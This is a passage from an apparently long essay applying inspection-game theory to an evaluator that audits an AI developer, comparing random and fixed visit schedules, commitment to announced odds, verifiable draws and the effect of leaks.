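A zero-sum game has approximate equilibria for every *ε* exactly when it has a value, according to Aspect and Ewerhart, who credit the result to Tijs. The Sion–Wolfe game has no value, so it has no approximate equilibria when *ε* is small. Whatever lotteries the two sides use, the evaluator could raise its chance of finding the lapse to almost 33.3%, or the developer could lower it to almost 28.6%. The gap is 4.8 percentage points, so at least one side can always gain about 2.4 points by changing its strategy.

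That is a small amount, and an evaluator is unlikely to know its chances that precisely. By using the lottery over the end of March, mid-year and the end of the year, it also guarantees itself at least a 28.6% chance of finding the lapse, whether or not the game has an equilibrium.

The evaluator can also restore a value by restricting only its own choices, because a zero-sum game with bounded payoffs has a value if either player has finitely many strategies. If the evaluator limits its visits to an evenly spaced calendar that includes mid-year, while the developer may still lapse at any moment, the Sion–Wolfe game has a value. The evaluator then finds the lapse 28.6% of the time, which is also the most it could guarantee without the calendar. If only the developer had to keep to a calendar, the figure would be 33.3%.

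A notice period moves the jump in payoffs from the visit to the announcement and shrinks it slightly, but doesn't remove it. Suppose the evaluator announces on 1 April that it will come in two weeks, and that the developer can't erase the traces of a lapse already under way. A lapse that started a minute before the announcement runs for two weeks until the visit. A developer that hasn't started yet now knows a visit is coming, so it can wait until the visit is over and then has 261 days with no further visit.

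An unpredictable delay does smooth out the jumps in payoffs. If the evaluator picks a date but flights and paperwork delay the visit by anything up to a week, a small shift in either player's date changes the average payoff only slightly. Glicksberg's theorem then applies, and even the Sion–Wolfe game has an equilibrium. The result still depends on whether the delay can carry the visit past the last moment of the year. If it can't, the developer lapses at that moment and always escapes. If it can, an evaluator that aims for the last moment finds such a lapse.

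Khan and colleagues mention a 2005 paper by Laraki and others, which found that approximate equilibria exist for every *ε* in a general class of timing games where play ends when the first player acts. The Sion–Wolfe game falls outside this class because its outcome depends on how far apart two dates are.

A newer result covers players who learn while they wait. In a *Dynkin game*, two players watch a situation that changes at random, each decides when to stop, and the payoff depends on who stops first and when. *On the value of non-Markovian Dynkin games with partial and asymmetric information* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, such a zero-sum game has a value even if each player sees only part of the situation and the two see different parts. The players use randomised stopping times, which are stopping rules that depend on both chance and what the player has seen. The proof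 defines closeness between these rules so that Sion's 1958 minimax theorem applies.

This is closer to the position of an evaluator that follows public incident reports while the developer watches its own systems. But the game would have to end with the first move, whether that is the evaluator's visit or the developer's lapse. That is reasonable if the developer gives up its plan once the evaluator arrives, but not if it waits for the evaluator to leave.

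### Calendars without an end

An equilibrium can also be missing when payoffs don't jump. Suppose the evaluator will visit once and the developer will lapse once, each on any future day it chooses. The evaluator finds the lapse if it visits after the lapse and misses it if it visits before. If both choose the same day, they draw. The statistician Abraham Wald described this game in 1945 as one in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins.

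Whatever lottery the developer uses, the evaluator can make its probability of winning as close to 1 as it likes by picking a day so distant that the lapse has almost certainly happened by then. The developer can likewise pick a day late enough to win almost certainly against any lottery the evaluator uses. Neither side can therefore guarantee itself any positive probability of winning, and the gap between what the evaluator can guarantee itself and what the developer can hold it to is as wide as possible.

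The payoffs here do not jump with small shifts in a date, because the dates are whole days and the smallest shift is one day. But the set of dates is not compact, because the days run on forever without approaching a last one. Adding a final date after all of these would make the set compact, but the payoffs would then jump at that date.

The two causes of failure are more closely related than they look. In the Sion–Wolfe game, if both dates fall before mid-year, the later one wins, and there is no last moment before mid-year. That part of the game is the contest over the larger number, confined to six months. Aspect and Ewerhart report a recent theorem by Holzman on games in which one player wins and the other loses. Such a game and all the smaller games inside it have values exactly when none of them is a contest over the larger number.

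If the calendar has no end, the evaluator also cannot make every future day equally likely, because the probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and would eventually exceed 1 if each were any larger. The evaluator can instead use a constant hazard rate. For example, if each quarter has a 1/4 chance of a visit, given that none has happened yet, the probabilities that the next visit comes in the first, second and third quarters are 1/4, 3/16 and 9/64, and the whole series adds up to 1.

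A player may have no best plan even without an opponent. Suppose a lapse is worth one unit more to the developer for every month it waits, perhaps because its models are becoming more valuable. The developer then always gains by waiting another month, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

Discounting solves this problem by making later gains count for less. If a gain loses 5% of its present value with each month of delay, a lapse after *n* months is worth *n* × 0.95^*n* today. This value rises until month 19, stays the same in month 20 and then falls, so the developer has a best plan again.

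Discounting also helps with two players, because it makes payoffs in the distant future almost worthless. At 5% a month, a payoff of 1 is worth less than 0.01 after 90 months. In the contest over the later date, suppose the winner receives the prize in the month the later player acts. If both choose month 90, neither can gain more than 0.01 by changing its date, so these choices form an approximate equilibrium. Without discounting, either could gain the whole prize by waiting one more month.

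This works only if the players care less about later payoffs. A company under pressure to launch a product probably does. An evaluator worried mainly about catastrophe may not want to treat one in eight years as a hundredth as bad as one today. It can get the same mathematical benefit from a fixed end date, for example by agreeing a programme of visits for two years at a time. The last weeks of each programme would then need the same care as the end of the year in the Sion–Wolfe game.

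### Changing what counts as a lottery

Khan and colleagues propose a more radical remedy, which is to require the probabilities of separate dates to add up to the probability of the whole list only when the list is finite. Ordinary probability theory also requires this for endless lists, a property called *countable additivity*. Without it, an evaluator could give every future day a probability of zero and all of them together a probability of 1, which is the uniform lottery that ordinary probability rules out. The evaluator could also choose a date "just before mid-year" that is later than any particular date before mid-year.

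With such *finitely additive* lotteries, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium. Khan and colleagues proved this for any number of players, any strategy sets (compact or not), and any jumps in the payoffs.

Different equilibria can give the players different payoffs, even in a zero-sum game. In the Sion–Wolfe game, the evaluator finds the lapse 30% of the time if both sides can get equally close to mid-year, and 33.3% of the time if the evaluator can get closer than the developer. In the contest over the largest number, either side may win or they may draw. Khan and colleagues accept this because they think a game with a continuous range of choices isn't fully specified until we know which large finite game it represents.

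Aspect and Ewerhart note, as others had before, that when both players use such lotteries, the average payoff can depend on the order in which one averages over their choices. Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by concentrating on equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite games, where the order makes no difference.

An evaluator also cannot draw a test date directly from one of these equilibria. Any real procedure for picking a date, whether it uses dice, a computer or slips in an urn, gives some particular dates a positive probability or spreads probability over them in the ordinary way. No procedure can pick a day uniformly at random from an endless calendar. To use one of these equilibria, the evaluator has to go back to the finite game behind it, with its real calendar, tie rule, and first and last dates, and solve that game.

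## Announcing the odds in advance: what commitment changes

In the game of evaluating or not, the evaluator averaged −1, no better than if it had evaluated in every period. It can do much better if it publishes its odds before the developer acts and then has to stick to them. It publishes the rule, such as a 21% chance of an evaluation each quarter, but keeps the result of each draw secret until its staff arrive.

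*Commitment* means binding oneself to a strategy that the other side sees before it chooses. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analysed commitment by an inspector who checks whether another party is keeping a promise. The inspection literature calls this form *inspector leadership*. Games with a leader and a follower are also called Stackelberg games, after an economist who took a model in which firms choose their output at the same time and let one firm choose first.

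### Slightly more than one in five

As before, an evaluation reduces the evaluator's payoff by 1 and always detects a lapse, while an undetected lapse reduces that payoff by 10. The developer gains 2 from an undetected lapse and loses 8 if caught. It therefore lapses if the announced odds of an evaluation are below 20% and complies if they are above.

| Announced chance of an evaluation | Developer's response | Evaluator's average payoff |
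|---|---|---|
| 0% | Lapses | −10 |
| 10% | Lapses | −9.1 |
| 19% | Lapses | −8.29 |
| 21% | Complies | −0.21 |
| 30% | Complies | −0.3 |
| 100% | Complies | −1 |

Committing to an evaluation probability slightly above 20% raises the evaluator's average payoff from −1 to nearly −0.2. The evaluator tests about as often as it did without commitment, but the developer now never lapses. Without commitment, the developer lapsed undetected in 8% of periods, which lowered the evaluator's average payoff by 0.8. The developer's average payoff is 0 in both cases.

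Higher penalties also work as common sense suggests. If the developer's loss rises from 8 to 18, the evaluator can halve its own losses by announcing odds of just over 10%, and the developer still complies. If evaluations miss half of all lapses, the evaluator must announce odds of just over 40%, and its payoff is nearly −0.4 instead of −2.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, found that a leader in a finite game does at least as well as in the equilibria of the same game without a leader. In a zero-sum game such as Diamond's, the leader does no better, because the evaluator's best lottery is just as effective when the developer knows the odds. Commitment helps the evaluator in the present game because the two sides' interests are not completely opposed. At odds of 20%, the evaluator's payoff is 8 higher if the developer complies than if it lapses,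 and the developer is no worse off by complying.

The developer would also like to announce its odds first. If it could commit to lapsing in 9.9% of periods, evaluations would not be worth their cost. The evaluator would not run them, and the developer's average payoff would be almost 0.2 instead of 0. Maschler ruled this out because a party that has promised to comply can't openly threaten to break its word. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, consider this reasonable for arms control. It seems just as reasonable for an AI company, which could hardly publish a plan to switch off its monitoring in one of every ten quarters.

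Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, write that various international safeguards systems notify the inspected party of their procedures in advance. A model with commitment may also describe ordinary behaviour better than one without it, in which some lapses always occur at equilibrium. According to the book chapter *Inspector Leadership*, inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases.

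### What happens at exactly 20%

The evaluator wants to announce the lowest odds at which the developer complies. At exactly 20%, however, the developer gets 0 whether it complies or lapses. The evaluator averages −0.2 if the developer complies and −8.2 if it lapses.

Suppose the developer lapses whenever it is indifferent. The evaluator then needs odds above 20%. It gets −0.21 at 21%, −0.201 at 20.1% and −0.2001 at 20.01%. By moving closer to 20%, it can get as close to −0.2 as it likes, but it can always do slightly better. It therefore has no best rule, and this version of the game has no equilibrium. The developer that wanted to lapse at the first moment after midnight had the same problem.

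By the usual convention, an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. Maschler assumed this, while von Stengel derives it from the definition of equilibrium. If the developer did anything else at 20%, the evaluator could gain by changing its odds slightly, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium. This shows what the developer must do in equilibrium, but it doesn't give a real company a reason to comply when it is indifferent.

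A better defence of the convention is that the evaluator hardly needs it, because announcing 20.1% leaves it only 0.001 worse off than announcing 20%. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, attribute to von Stengel and Zamir the general result that, in almost all finite games, a leader can get as close as it likes to its payoff under the convention, even if every tie goes against it.

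However, Bulinski and colleagues also show that the exact optimum is usually a bad choice. They draw both players' payoffs at random and find that, with probability 1, there is a single best commitment. If it involves randomisation, it is *unstable*, meaning that the follower always has another reply that is equally good for itself and worse for the leader. The 20% rule is therefore typical in being unstable, and the loss of 8 from the unfavourable reply shows how much can depend on how the follower breaks a tie.

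An evaluator should announce slightly higher odds than it calculates it needs, because its estimates of the developer's payoffs will be rough. In this example, announcing odds one percentage point too high lowers the evaluator's payoff by 0.01, while announcing them one point too low lowers it by about 8. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) proposes that the leader (here, the evaluator) plan for the follower's most damaging reply among those that give the follower close to its best payoff. If the developer might lapse even when doing so lowers its average payoff by up to 0.5, the evaluator needs odds of just over 25%.

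Similarly, suppose the evaluator knows only that the developer's gain from a lapse is between 1 and 3, with every value equally likely. Its best rule is then to evaluate in just over 27% of periods, which deters even a developer that would gain 3. The evaluator's payoff is only about 0.07 per period lower than if it knew the gain was 2.

A small margin doesn't always solve the problem. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) describes a guard who can protect four targets only in certain combinations. If the attacker breaks ties in the guard's favour, the guard's best plan yields a payoff of −1/3. But no small change to that plan makes the attacker strictly prefer the target the guard wants it to attack, and the guard can secure at most close to −2/3 with such changes. A different plan secures almost −1/2.

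An evaluator could face this problem if its staff always examined the same groups of teams together, because it couldn't then raise the odds of examining one team without raising them for others. It should compare plans by what each guarantees if the developer breaks ties against the evaluator.

Ties are also less likely to be broken in the evaluator's favour if it announces one rule to several developers whose choices affect each other. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts that a single indifferent follower might choose the action the leader prefers. With several followers, the leader's preferred equilibrium may be worse for all of them than another equilibrium, so the leader has little reason to expect them to play it and may prefer to plan for the worst case.

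### Commitment over a whole year

Maschler also solved Dresher's game, in which the evaluator has a fixed number of evaluations per year, for an evaluator that commits to its odds. Von Stengel extended the result to a developer that intends several lapses. The evaluator uses the same random schedule as it would without commitment. Instead of randomising, the developer complies while any evaluations remain and then lapses in every period, up to the number of lapses it intends, so the evaluator never catches one.

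The table uses four quarters and one intended lapse. The developer gains 1 if the lapse succeeds and loses 1 if the evaluator catches it. A caught lapse is half as bad for the evaluator as a missed one.

| Evaluations a year | Evaluator's average without commitment | Evaluator's average with commitment | Years with a lapse, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.86 | −0.60 | 60% |
| 2 | −0.71 | −0.27 | 27% |
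| 3 | −0.53 | −0.07 | 7% |

All of the remaining lapses happen after the last evaluation, and commitment can't prevent those.

The developer is again indifferent in every quarter in which it complies, unless it already knows that a visit is certain. With one evaluation, the best schedule gave each of the first three quarters a 20% chance and the fourth a 40% chance. The evaluator can break the tie by moving some of the fourth quarter's probability to the earlier quarters, for example to make the chances 21%, 21%, 21% and 37%. The developer then strictly prefers to wait for the visit, and the evaluator averages −0.63 instead of −0.60.

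An evaluator that can commit may do better by deciding at random each quarter whether to visit than by making a fixed number of visits a year. The developer from the earlier example, which gains 2 from a lapse and loses 8 if caught, would still lapse in three years out of eight if it faced exactly one visit a year. With a 21% chance of a visit each quarter, it complies all year, and the evaluator makes only 0.84 visits a year on average.

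### Why would the evaluator turn up?

If the announcement works, the developer complies and every evaluation finds nothing. By the time the draw calls for a visit, the announcement has already had its effect, so the evaluator can save 1 by skipping the visit. A developer that expects this will ignore the announcement and lapse, which returns both sides to the game without commitment. As von Stengel notes, the result depends on the inspector's power to commit, since an inspector without it wouldn't inspect a party it expected to comply.

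A law could oblige the evaluator to follow the draw. The Illinois law limits its auditors' discretion by not letting them skip a year, but it doesn't require random dates. Somebody would also have to enforce a duty to follow the draw against the evaluator, and the duty would have little effect if the evaluator's funders could cut its budget whenever visits found nothing.

Reputation can hold the evaluator to its announced odds without a law if it expects to deal with the developer for years. Skipping a visit raises the evaluator's payoff by 1 now. If the developer finds out and never believes an announcement again, the evaluator's average payoff falls from about −0.2 to −1, a loss of 0.8 in every later period. The evaluator should therefore do what it announced as long as it values each period's payoff at 56% or more of the previous period's, which most permanent institutions would.

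The weak point is that the developer has to detect the cheating, and a quarter in which the evaluator skipped a required visit looks the same as one in which the draw didn't call for a visit. With odds of 21%, even an honest evaluator stays away for six quarters in a row about 24% of the time. The developer would need many years of records to catch a cheat. In the meantime, the developer might take an honest evaluator's absence as a sign of staff shortages, as the firm does in Lukyanov's model.

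The evaluator could also delegate the visits to someone who wants to make them. Agarwal and colleagues point to economic research in which a principal that can't commit to inspections restores commitment by delegating them to a separately rewarded supervisor. For example, a contractor that earned a fee for every visit selected by the random draw would not want to skip any. But the supervisor and the party it monitors may collude. A contractor might warn the developer, or collect the fee for a very superficial visit.

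### A draw that others can check

Reputation would be much more effective if the developer could check each draw. Von Stengel imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel whose odds others can verify. The developer can't watch the wheel because it would see the result, so it has to check the draw afterwards.

The simplest method is a sealed date. On 1 January the evaluator draws a date, adds a long string of random characters, and puts both through a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It is practically impossible to recover the text from its fingerprint or to find a second text with the same fingerprint. The evaluator publishes the fingerprint immediately and reveals the date and the random string at the end of the year, so anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the fingerprints match. Without the random string, the developer could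 work out the date as soon as the fingerprint was published, by calculating the fingerprints of all 365 possible dates and seeing which one matched.

A match proves that the evaluator didn't change the date during the year, but not that it chose the date at random. It might have picked a week that suited its staff. Adding a public source of random numbers closes this gap. For a quarterly draw with odds of 21%, the procedure could be:

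1. The two sides agree that a number from 0 to 20 means a visit and a number from 21 to 99 means none. They also agree on a public source, such as a particular lottery draw, and on how to turn its result into a number from 0 to 99.
2. Before the lottery draw, the evaluator picks a secret number from 0 to 99 at random and publishes its fingerprint, again with a random string mixed in.
3. After the lottery draw, the evaluator adds the public number to its secret number and keeps the last two digits. If the secret number is 58 and the public one is 52, the sum is 110, the result is 10, and the evaluator visits.
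4. When the quarter is over, the evaluator publishes the secret number and the random string. The developer checks the fingerprint, repeats the sum and compares the result with what the evaluator did.

During the quarter, the developer knows only the 52, so the secret number could still be anything from 0 to 99 and the chance of a visit is still 21%. The evaluator can't control the result, because it had to fix the 58 before anyone knew the 52. It can still cheat only by skipping a visit and then refusing to reveal the secret number, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a broken promise.

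The procedure also protects the developer from an evaluator that visits more often than it announced. But it can't show that a visit was thorough. An evaluator that wanted to save money could turn up as the draw required and do half the work. If its evaluations then caught only half of all lapses, odds of 21% would no longer deter the developer. So a credible commitment also has to cover what happens during a visit, such as how many days the evaluators will work and which records they will examine.

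### If the draw leaks

If the developer always learned the result early, it would lapse in every period without a visit. With odds of 21%, the evaluator would average −8.11, hardly better than never evaluating.

Even occasional leaks quickly reduce the benefit of commitment. Suppose the developer learns the result of the draw in some periods and has only the published odds in the rest. If 5% of draws leak, the evaluator's average payoff falls from −0.21 to about −0.6. If 10% leak, it falls to −1 and the benefit is gone. Raising the odds doesn't help then, because the extra evaluations cost as much as they save. Above 10%, the evaluator does better by evaluating in every period than by randomising. This threshold equals the cost of an evaluation divided by the harm of a missed lapse, so it is lower when a missed lapse does more harm.

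The evaluator can't detect a leak of the dates from its own findings, because a developer that knows the dates and a developer that always complies both pass every evaluation. The company in Burnat and Davidson's simulation is an example of the first kind.

Partial leaks are harder to plan for. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies attackers who see part of a guard's plan for the day. Even in the simplest of these games, a key step in calculating the guard's best strategy is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The paper therefore also develops approximate methods, which did better in its experiments than the existing way of choosing plans at random.

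An evaluator can limit the damage from a leak by drawing late. If a schedule sealed on 1 January leaks, the developer knows the dates for the whole year, whereas a leaked quarterly draw reveals only one quarter. The public number also helps, because even the evaluator's own staff don't know whether they will be travelling until it appears. The draw must still leave them enough time to book flights and obtain passes.

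## When random timing beats a fixed schedule, and when it does not

An evaluator may not need random dates, even if it can commit to them. Fixed dates are easier to organise, and anyone can see whether the evaluator kept to them, so random timing is worth the extra effort only if it deters more lapses per visit. Whether it does depends largely on what happens to a developer's lapse between one visit and the next.

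### Can the developer undo the lapse in time?

Suppose the developer gains 1 for each month a lapse lasts and loses 6 if a visit finds it. The evaluator can visit as often as it likes, but each visit costs money, so it wants to deter lapses with as few visits as possible. Unlike Dresher's and Diamond's games, this one has no end date and no fixed number of visits for the developer to count.

If the developer can undo the lapse in a moment and leave no trace, visits on known dates don't deter it. With a visit every six months, the developer lapses between visits, complies on the day of each one and gains almost 6 each time. Monthly visits or a larger penalty wouldn't stop it either.

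A constant hazard rate of 1/6 a month, or about one chance in 183 each day, deters the same developer at every moment. A one-day lapse earns the developer about 0.033, and the expected penalty is 6/183, also about 0.033. At a slightly higher rate, the developer loses on average. This takes an average of two visits a year. Fewer would not be enough, because the hazard rate would then fall below 1/6 at some point and the developer could gain by lapsing then.

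Suppose the developer can't undo the lapse, for example because it trained a model on data it had promised not to use and the records are permanent. If visits take place every six months, a developer that lapses right after one visit gains 6 by the next and then loses 6. It gains less if it starts later. If visits are random with a hazard rate of 1/6 per month, the next one is six months away on average whenever the lapse starts, so the developer again gains 6 on average and loses 6. Fixed and random visits therefore deter equally well here, and the evaluator makes the same number of visits on average.

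Some random schedules work less well. The earlier coin toss between 2 January and 30 December gives the developer a long stretch with no risk of evaluation. Under a constant hazard rate, the developer learns nothing from a quiet period about when the next evaluation will come.

Many lapses fall between these extremes because the developer can undo them but needs time to do so. The table gives the number of visits that deters the developer in each case.

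| Time needed to undo a lapse | Fixed visits a year | Random visits a year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | No number is enough | 2 |
| One week | 52 | 2 |
| One month | 12 | 2 |
| Three months | 4 | 2 |
| Six months or more | 2 | 2 |

If the developer knows when evaluations will happen, they can't be further apart than the time it needs to clean up, or it will lapse after one evaluation and clean up before the next. Randomly timed evaluations can be further apart because the developer doesn't know when to start cleaning up.

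The case for random timing therefore depends largely, but not entirely, on reversibility. With an average of two random visits a year, about one year in seven has none, which is a problem if the evaluator also needs up-to-date information. No schedule deters a lapse that the developer can undo after the evaluators arrive but before they start testing.

### Incentives or information

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) combines the need for information and the need for deterrence in one model. A firm's quality is either high or low. Shocks hit the firm at an average rate *λ*, and after each one its quality is high with a probability equal to its current effort. Even full effort leaves some chance of low quality. Only the firm sees its effort, and the public learns its quality only from an inspection.

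The firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the probability the public assigns to its quality being high. There are no fines, so a bad result hurts the firm only through its reputation. The regulator commits to a schedule in advance and wants the firm to make a full effort at all times. For an AI developer, "quality" could mean whether its safeguards are in good order.

Effort today pays off only if its effect survives until the next inspection. A shock in the meantime may wipe it out, and the firm also discounts later income at a rate *r*. If *T* is the time until the next inspection and *k* is the cost of effort, the firm makes a full effort as long as

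the average of *e*^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*) ≥ *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*

at every moment. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with time in years, *r* is 0.1, *λ* is 1 and *k* is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.22. Fixed inspections then have to take place every 1.4 years. Random inspections with a constant hazard rate need to take place only once every 3.2 years on average, so the regulator makes fewer than half as many.

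Fixed dates give the firm far more incentive than it needs as an inspection approaches. The left-hand side is exactly 0.22 right after an inspection but climbs to 1 just before the next one, whereas a constant hazard rate keeps it at 0.22 throughout. Random timing makes this saving possible because inspections have less force the further away they are. An inspection today counts for 1 and one in two years counts for 0.11, so an even chance of either counts for 0.56, while a certain inspection in one year counts for only 0.33. Permanent evidence of a lapse wouldn't lose force over time, which is why fixed and random visits came out equal in the example of the forbidden training data.

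Varas and colleagues prove that a constant hazard rate is best when the regulator cares about inspections only as an incentive. The result changes if the regulator values the information itself. A school authority, for example, can use it to direct children to better schools.

Right after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality and would learn nothing from another, but this knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the inspection found high quality, and that under full effort quality is high half the time in the long run. The probability that it is still high drops to 89% after three months, 68% after a year and 57% after two years, then levels off towards 50%. The best time to inspect again is when the regulator has become uncertain enough for the result to be worth the cost. A random date would sometimes be too early and sometimes too late, so periodic reviews are best if the firm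 needs no incentive to make an effort.

When both purposes matter, the best policy can still be periodic or purely random, but between those cases it has three parts. After each inspection there is a quiet spell of fixed length. At the end of it, the regulator inspects with some probability. If it doesn't, inspections follow a constant hazard rate until one takes place, and the cycle starts again. For a quiet spell of length *s*, and with *q* for the 0.22 above, the probability of an inspection at the end of the spell is

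*q*(*e*^((*r* + *λ*)*s*) − 1)/(1 − *q*).

The table applies this formula to the same example.

| Quiet spell | Chance of an inspection when it ends | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | No special date | 3.2 years |
| 6 months | 21% | 3.1 years |
| 1 year | 57% | 2.4 years |
| 1.4 years | 100% | 1.4 years |

The quiet spell spares the regulator inspections that would teach it little. It also weakens the firm's incentives just after an inspection, but the extra chance of an inspection at the end of the spell makes up for this. If the regulator went straight to its usual random inspections after a quiet year, without that extra chance, the left-hand side of the condition would be only 0.07 at the start of the year, a third of what the firm needs. After the spell, the regulator's uncertainty grows ever more slowly, so it gains little by waiting for a better moment. A constant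 hazard rate is then best because it is the cheapest way to keep up the firm's effort.

In this example, a quiet spell of six months requires only about 5% more inspections than no quiet spell, but a spell of a year requires about a third more. A regulator with many firms can run the policy with two lists. It puts recently inspected firms on the first list and does not inspect them while they are there. When a firm's time on that list is up, the regulator either inspects it or moves it to the second list. The regulator picks firms from the second list at random, regardless of how long they have waited.

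If inspections cost little, the regulator inspects so often to gather information that the firm needs no further incentive, and fixed dates are best. High effort costs for the firm make random dates more attractive. The length of the period without inspections can also depend on the last result. British schools with poor results were inspected every two years and outstanding ones every five, and the model produces this pattern if information about weak schools is worth more.

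These results assume that the regulator is fairly patient. If it discounted its costs faster than the firm's incentives fade, fixed dates would be best even if it placed no value on information. A lottery makes some inspections earlier and others later, and a very impatient regulator would give too much weight to the cost of the early ones.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The developer's conduct can also affect how quickly an inspection's effect on incentives weakens the further in the future it is. Achim and Knoepfle (2024) report in *Relational enforcement* that Ball and Knoepfle found random inspections give the best incentives when the task is to avoid a breakdown, and fixed dates give the best incentives when the task is to achieve a breakthrough.

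In the model, a project continues until it succeeds, an accident ends it, or the developer fails an inspection. Work makes success more likely and accidents less likely. The developer would rather not work, but it loses the rest of the project if an inspection reveals a lapse. In the basic version, evidence of a lapse never disappears. The evaluator commits to the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the developer working.

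An inspection threatens a developer only if its project is still running when the inspection happens. Suppose the work is pure maintenance, like guarding a nuclear plant, and a developer that lapses has a 50% chance of an accident in every six months, while one that complies has no accidents. For innovation, suppose a developer that complies has a 50% chance of finishing in every six months, while one that lapses never finishes. The table compares a guaranteed inspection in six months with a coin toss between an inspection now and one in a year.

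| | Visit in six months | Visit straight away or in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance: chance that a visit catches a lapsing developer | 50% | 62.5% |
| Maintenance: chance that the evaluator has to visit a complying developer | 100% | 100% |
| Innovation: chance that a visit catches a lapsing developer | 100% | 100% |
| Innovation: chance that the evaluator has to visit a complying developer | 50% | 62.5% |

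In the maintenance case, the coin toss makes the threat stronger at no extra cost. A lapsing developer may well lose the project within months anyway, so it behaves as if it were impatient, caring a lot about a visit tomorrow but hardly at all about one in a year. In the innovation case, lapsing keeps the project going, which makes the developer effectively patient because it will still be there in a year. A complying developer may have finished by then, which would save the evaluator a visit, so visiting early adds cost without adding deterrence.

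If the coin toss were used as an actual schedule, it would again create a long safe stretch. In the maintenance case, a constant hazard rate avoids this and keeps the advantage of uncertainty. If conduct affects successes and accidents equally, fixed and random dates cost the same, as they did for the lapse that the developer couldn't undo.

Random and fixed schedules can differ considerably in cost. Suppose the developer gets a payoff of 2 if it always lapses and is never inspected, and 1.25 if it always complies. If a visit's present value falls with delay twice as fast when the developer complies as when it lapses, the best random schedule costs the evaluator 83% more than the best fixed one. If it falls half as fast, the random schedule costs 24% less.

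If lapses leave evidence only gradually, the evaluator has a reason to space out its visits, because a developer that has just passed one inspection would probably pass another the next day. Periodic dates are then still best for innovation, and for maintenance when the risk of accidents is moderate. If that risk is high enough, the best policy has the same three parts as in Varas and colleagues' model: a period with no visits, a chance of a visit when it ends, and a constant hazard rate after that. The evaluator in the gradual-evidence model puts no value on information, so the same kind of schedule is best in the two models for quite different reasons.

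If evidence disappears quickly once the developer returns to work, random dates become best again, because the developer could work hard just before an inspection whose date it knew. This matters more than whether the work is innovation or maintenance.

### Too few visits to deter everywhere

All these schedules assume that the evaluator can afford enough visits. In the first example, a lapse that the developer can undo earns 1 a month and carries a penalty of 6 if caught, and deterring it takes two random visits a year. An evaluator that can afford only one a year could set the hazard rate at 1/12 a month. The expected penalty would then be 0.5 a month, less than the gain, so the developer would lapse all year.

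The evaluator does better by announcing that visits can take place only between January and June, with a hazard rate of 1/6 a month. It still makes one visit a year on average, but the developer now complies for six months. The evaluator loses no deterrence by skipping the second half of the year, because it wasn't deterring anything then.

Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) makes this argument with the example of police on a road. If there are few police and drivers don't know where they are, drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce their positions, drivers at least slow down there. With enough police, secrecy is better because the risk of a fine is high enough to deter speeding on every mile. The police can also announce a stretch of road and patrol it at random, as the California Highway Patrol did on 250 miles of Interstate 80 to target drunk driving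 over the July 4 weekend of 2004.

How far the evaluator should concentrate its checks depends on how much the developer gains from a lapse. An earlier version of Lazear's paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), gives an example with 100 items that students might learn and ten exam questions. For evaluations, the equivalent is 100 occasions for a lapse, ten checks and a penalty of 0.5, with the gain from a lapse varying between 0 and 1.

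| Gains from a lapse | Lapses deterred if the checks are secret | Lapses deterred if the evaluator announces them |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly large | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Mostly small | 9.75 | 7.5 |

Spreading ten checks over 100 occasions cuts the expected penalty per occasion to 0.05, which is enough to outweigh many small temptations but hardly any large ones.

Announced checks are useful only if they fall in periods that matter. An evaluator would presumably choose the periods in which a lapse could do the most harm. If no period stands out, it can pick one at random, as long as it tells the developer in advance. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, found that the best strategy for minimising crime can include short spells of intense policing, even when the people police target are no more likely to offend than anyone else.

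Announcing a period does not by itself deter lapses that the developer can undo at once. The visits between January and June deter them only because the exact dates are secret. If the evaluator announced a single day, the developer would need to comply only on that day.

### When nobody can check the draw

Varas and colleagues, Ball and Knoepfle, and Lazear all assume that the evaluator keeps to its announced rule. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), an earlier version of Achim and Knoepfle's paper, drops this assumption and finds that the evaluator gains nothing from random dates.

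The firm in their model knows whether it complies with the rules and reports this to the regulator. As in Varas and colleagues' model, shocks can change whether the firm complies, and effort makes compliance more likely but not certain. The regulator can impose fines up to a limit. It wants the firm to make full effort and report every failure, with as few inspections as possible.

In the regulator's best equilibrium, it inspects at fixed intervals as long as the firm reports compliance. If the firm reports a failure, inspections stop and the firm pays a fine until it complies again. The firm also pays a lump sum when it reports the failure, and this sum is smaller the earlier in the inspection cycle it reports. Without that reduction, a firm that had just fallen out of compliance would rather keep quiet and hope to recover before the next inspection.

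Fixed dates are best here because the regulator cannot commit to following a random schedule, not because the firm self-reports. Suppose the regulator's private draw can set the inspection for May or September. The regulator will follow the draw only if it does equally well in both cases. Waiting until September saves it money, so something worse for it must follow a September inspection to cancel out the saving, for example more inspections later. But then the regulator would do just as well by always inspecting in May. Wagner and Knoepfle prove that it can replace every random date with the earliest possible one in this way, at no extra cost and without weakening the firm's incentives.

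If the firm knows the inspection date, it notices immediately when the regulator fails to turn up. It can then stop making an effort, which leaves the regulator worse off than if it had inspected. Each scheduled visit also shows the firm that the regulator is still watching.

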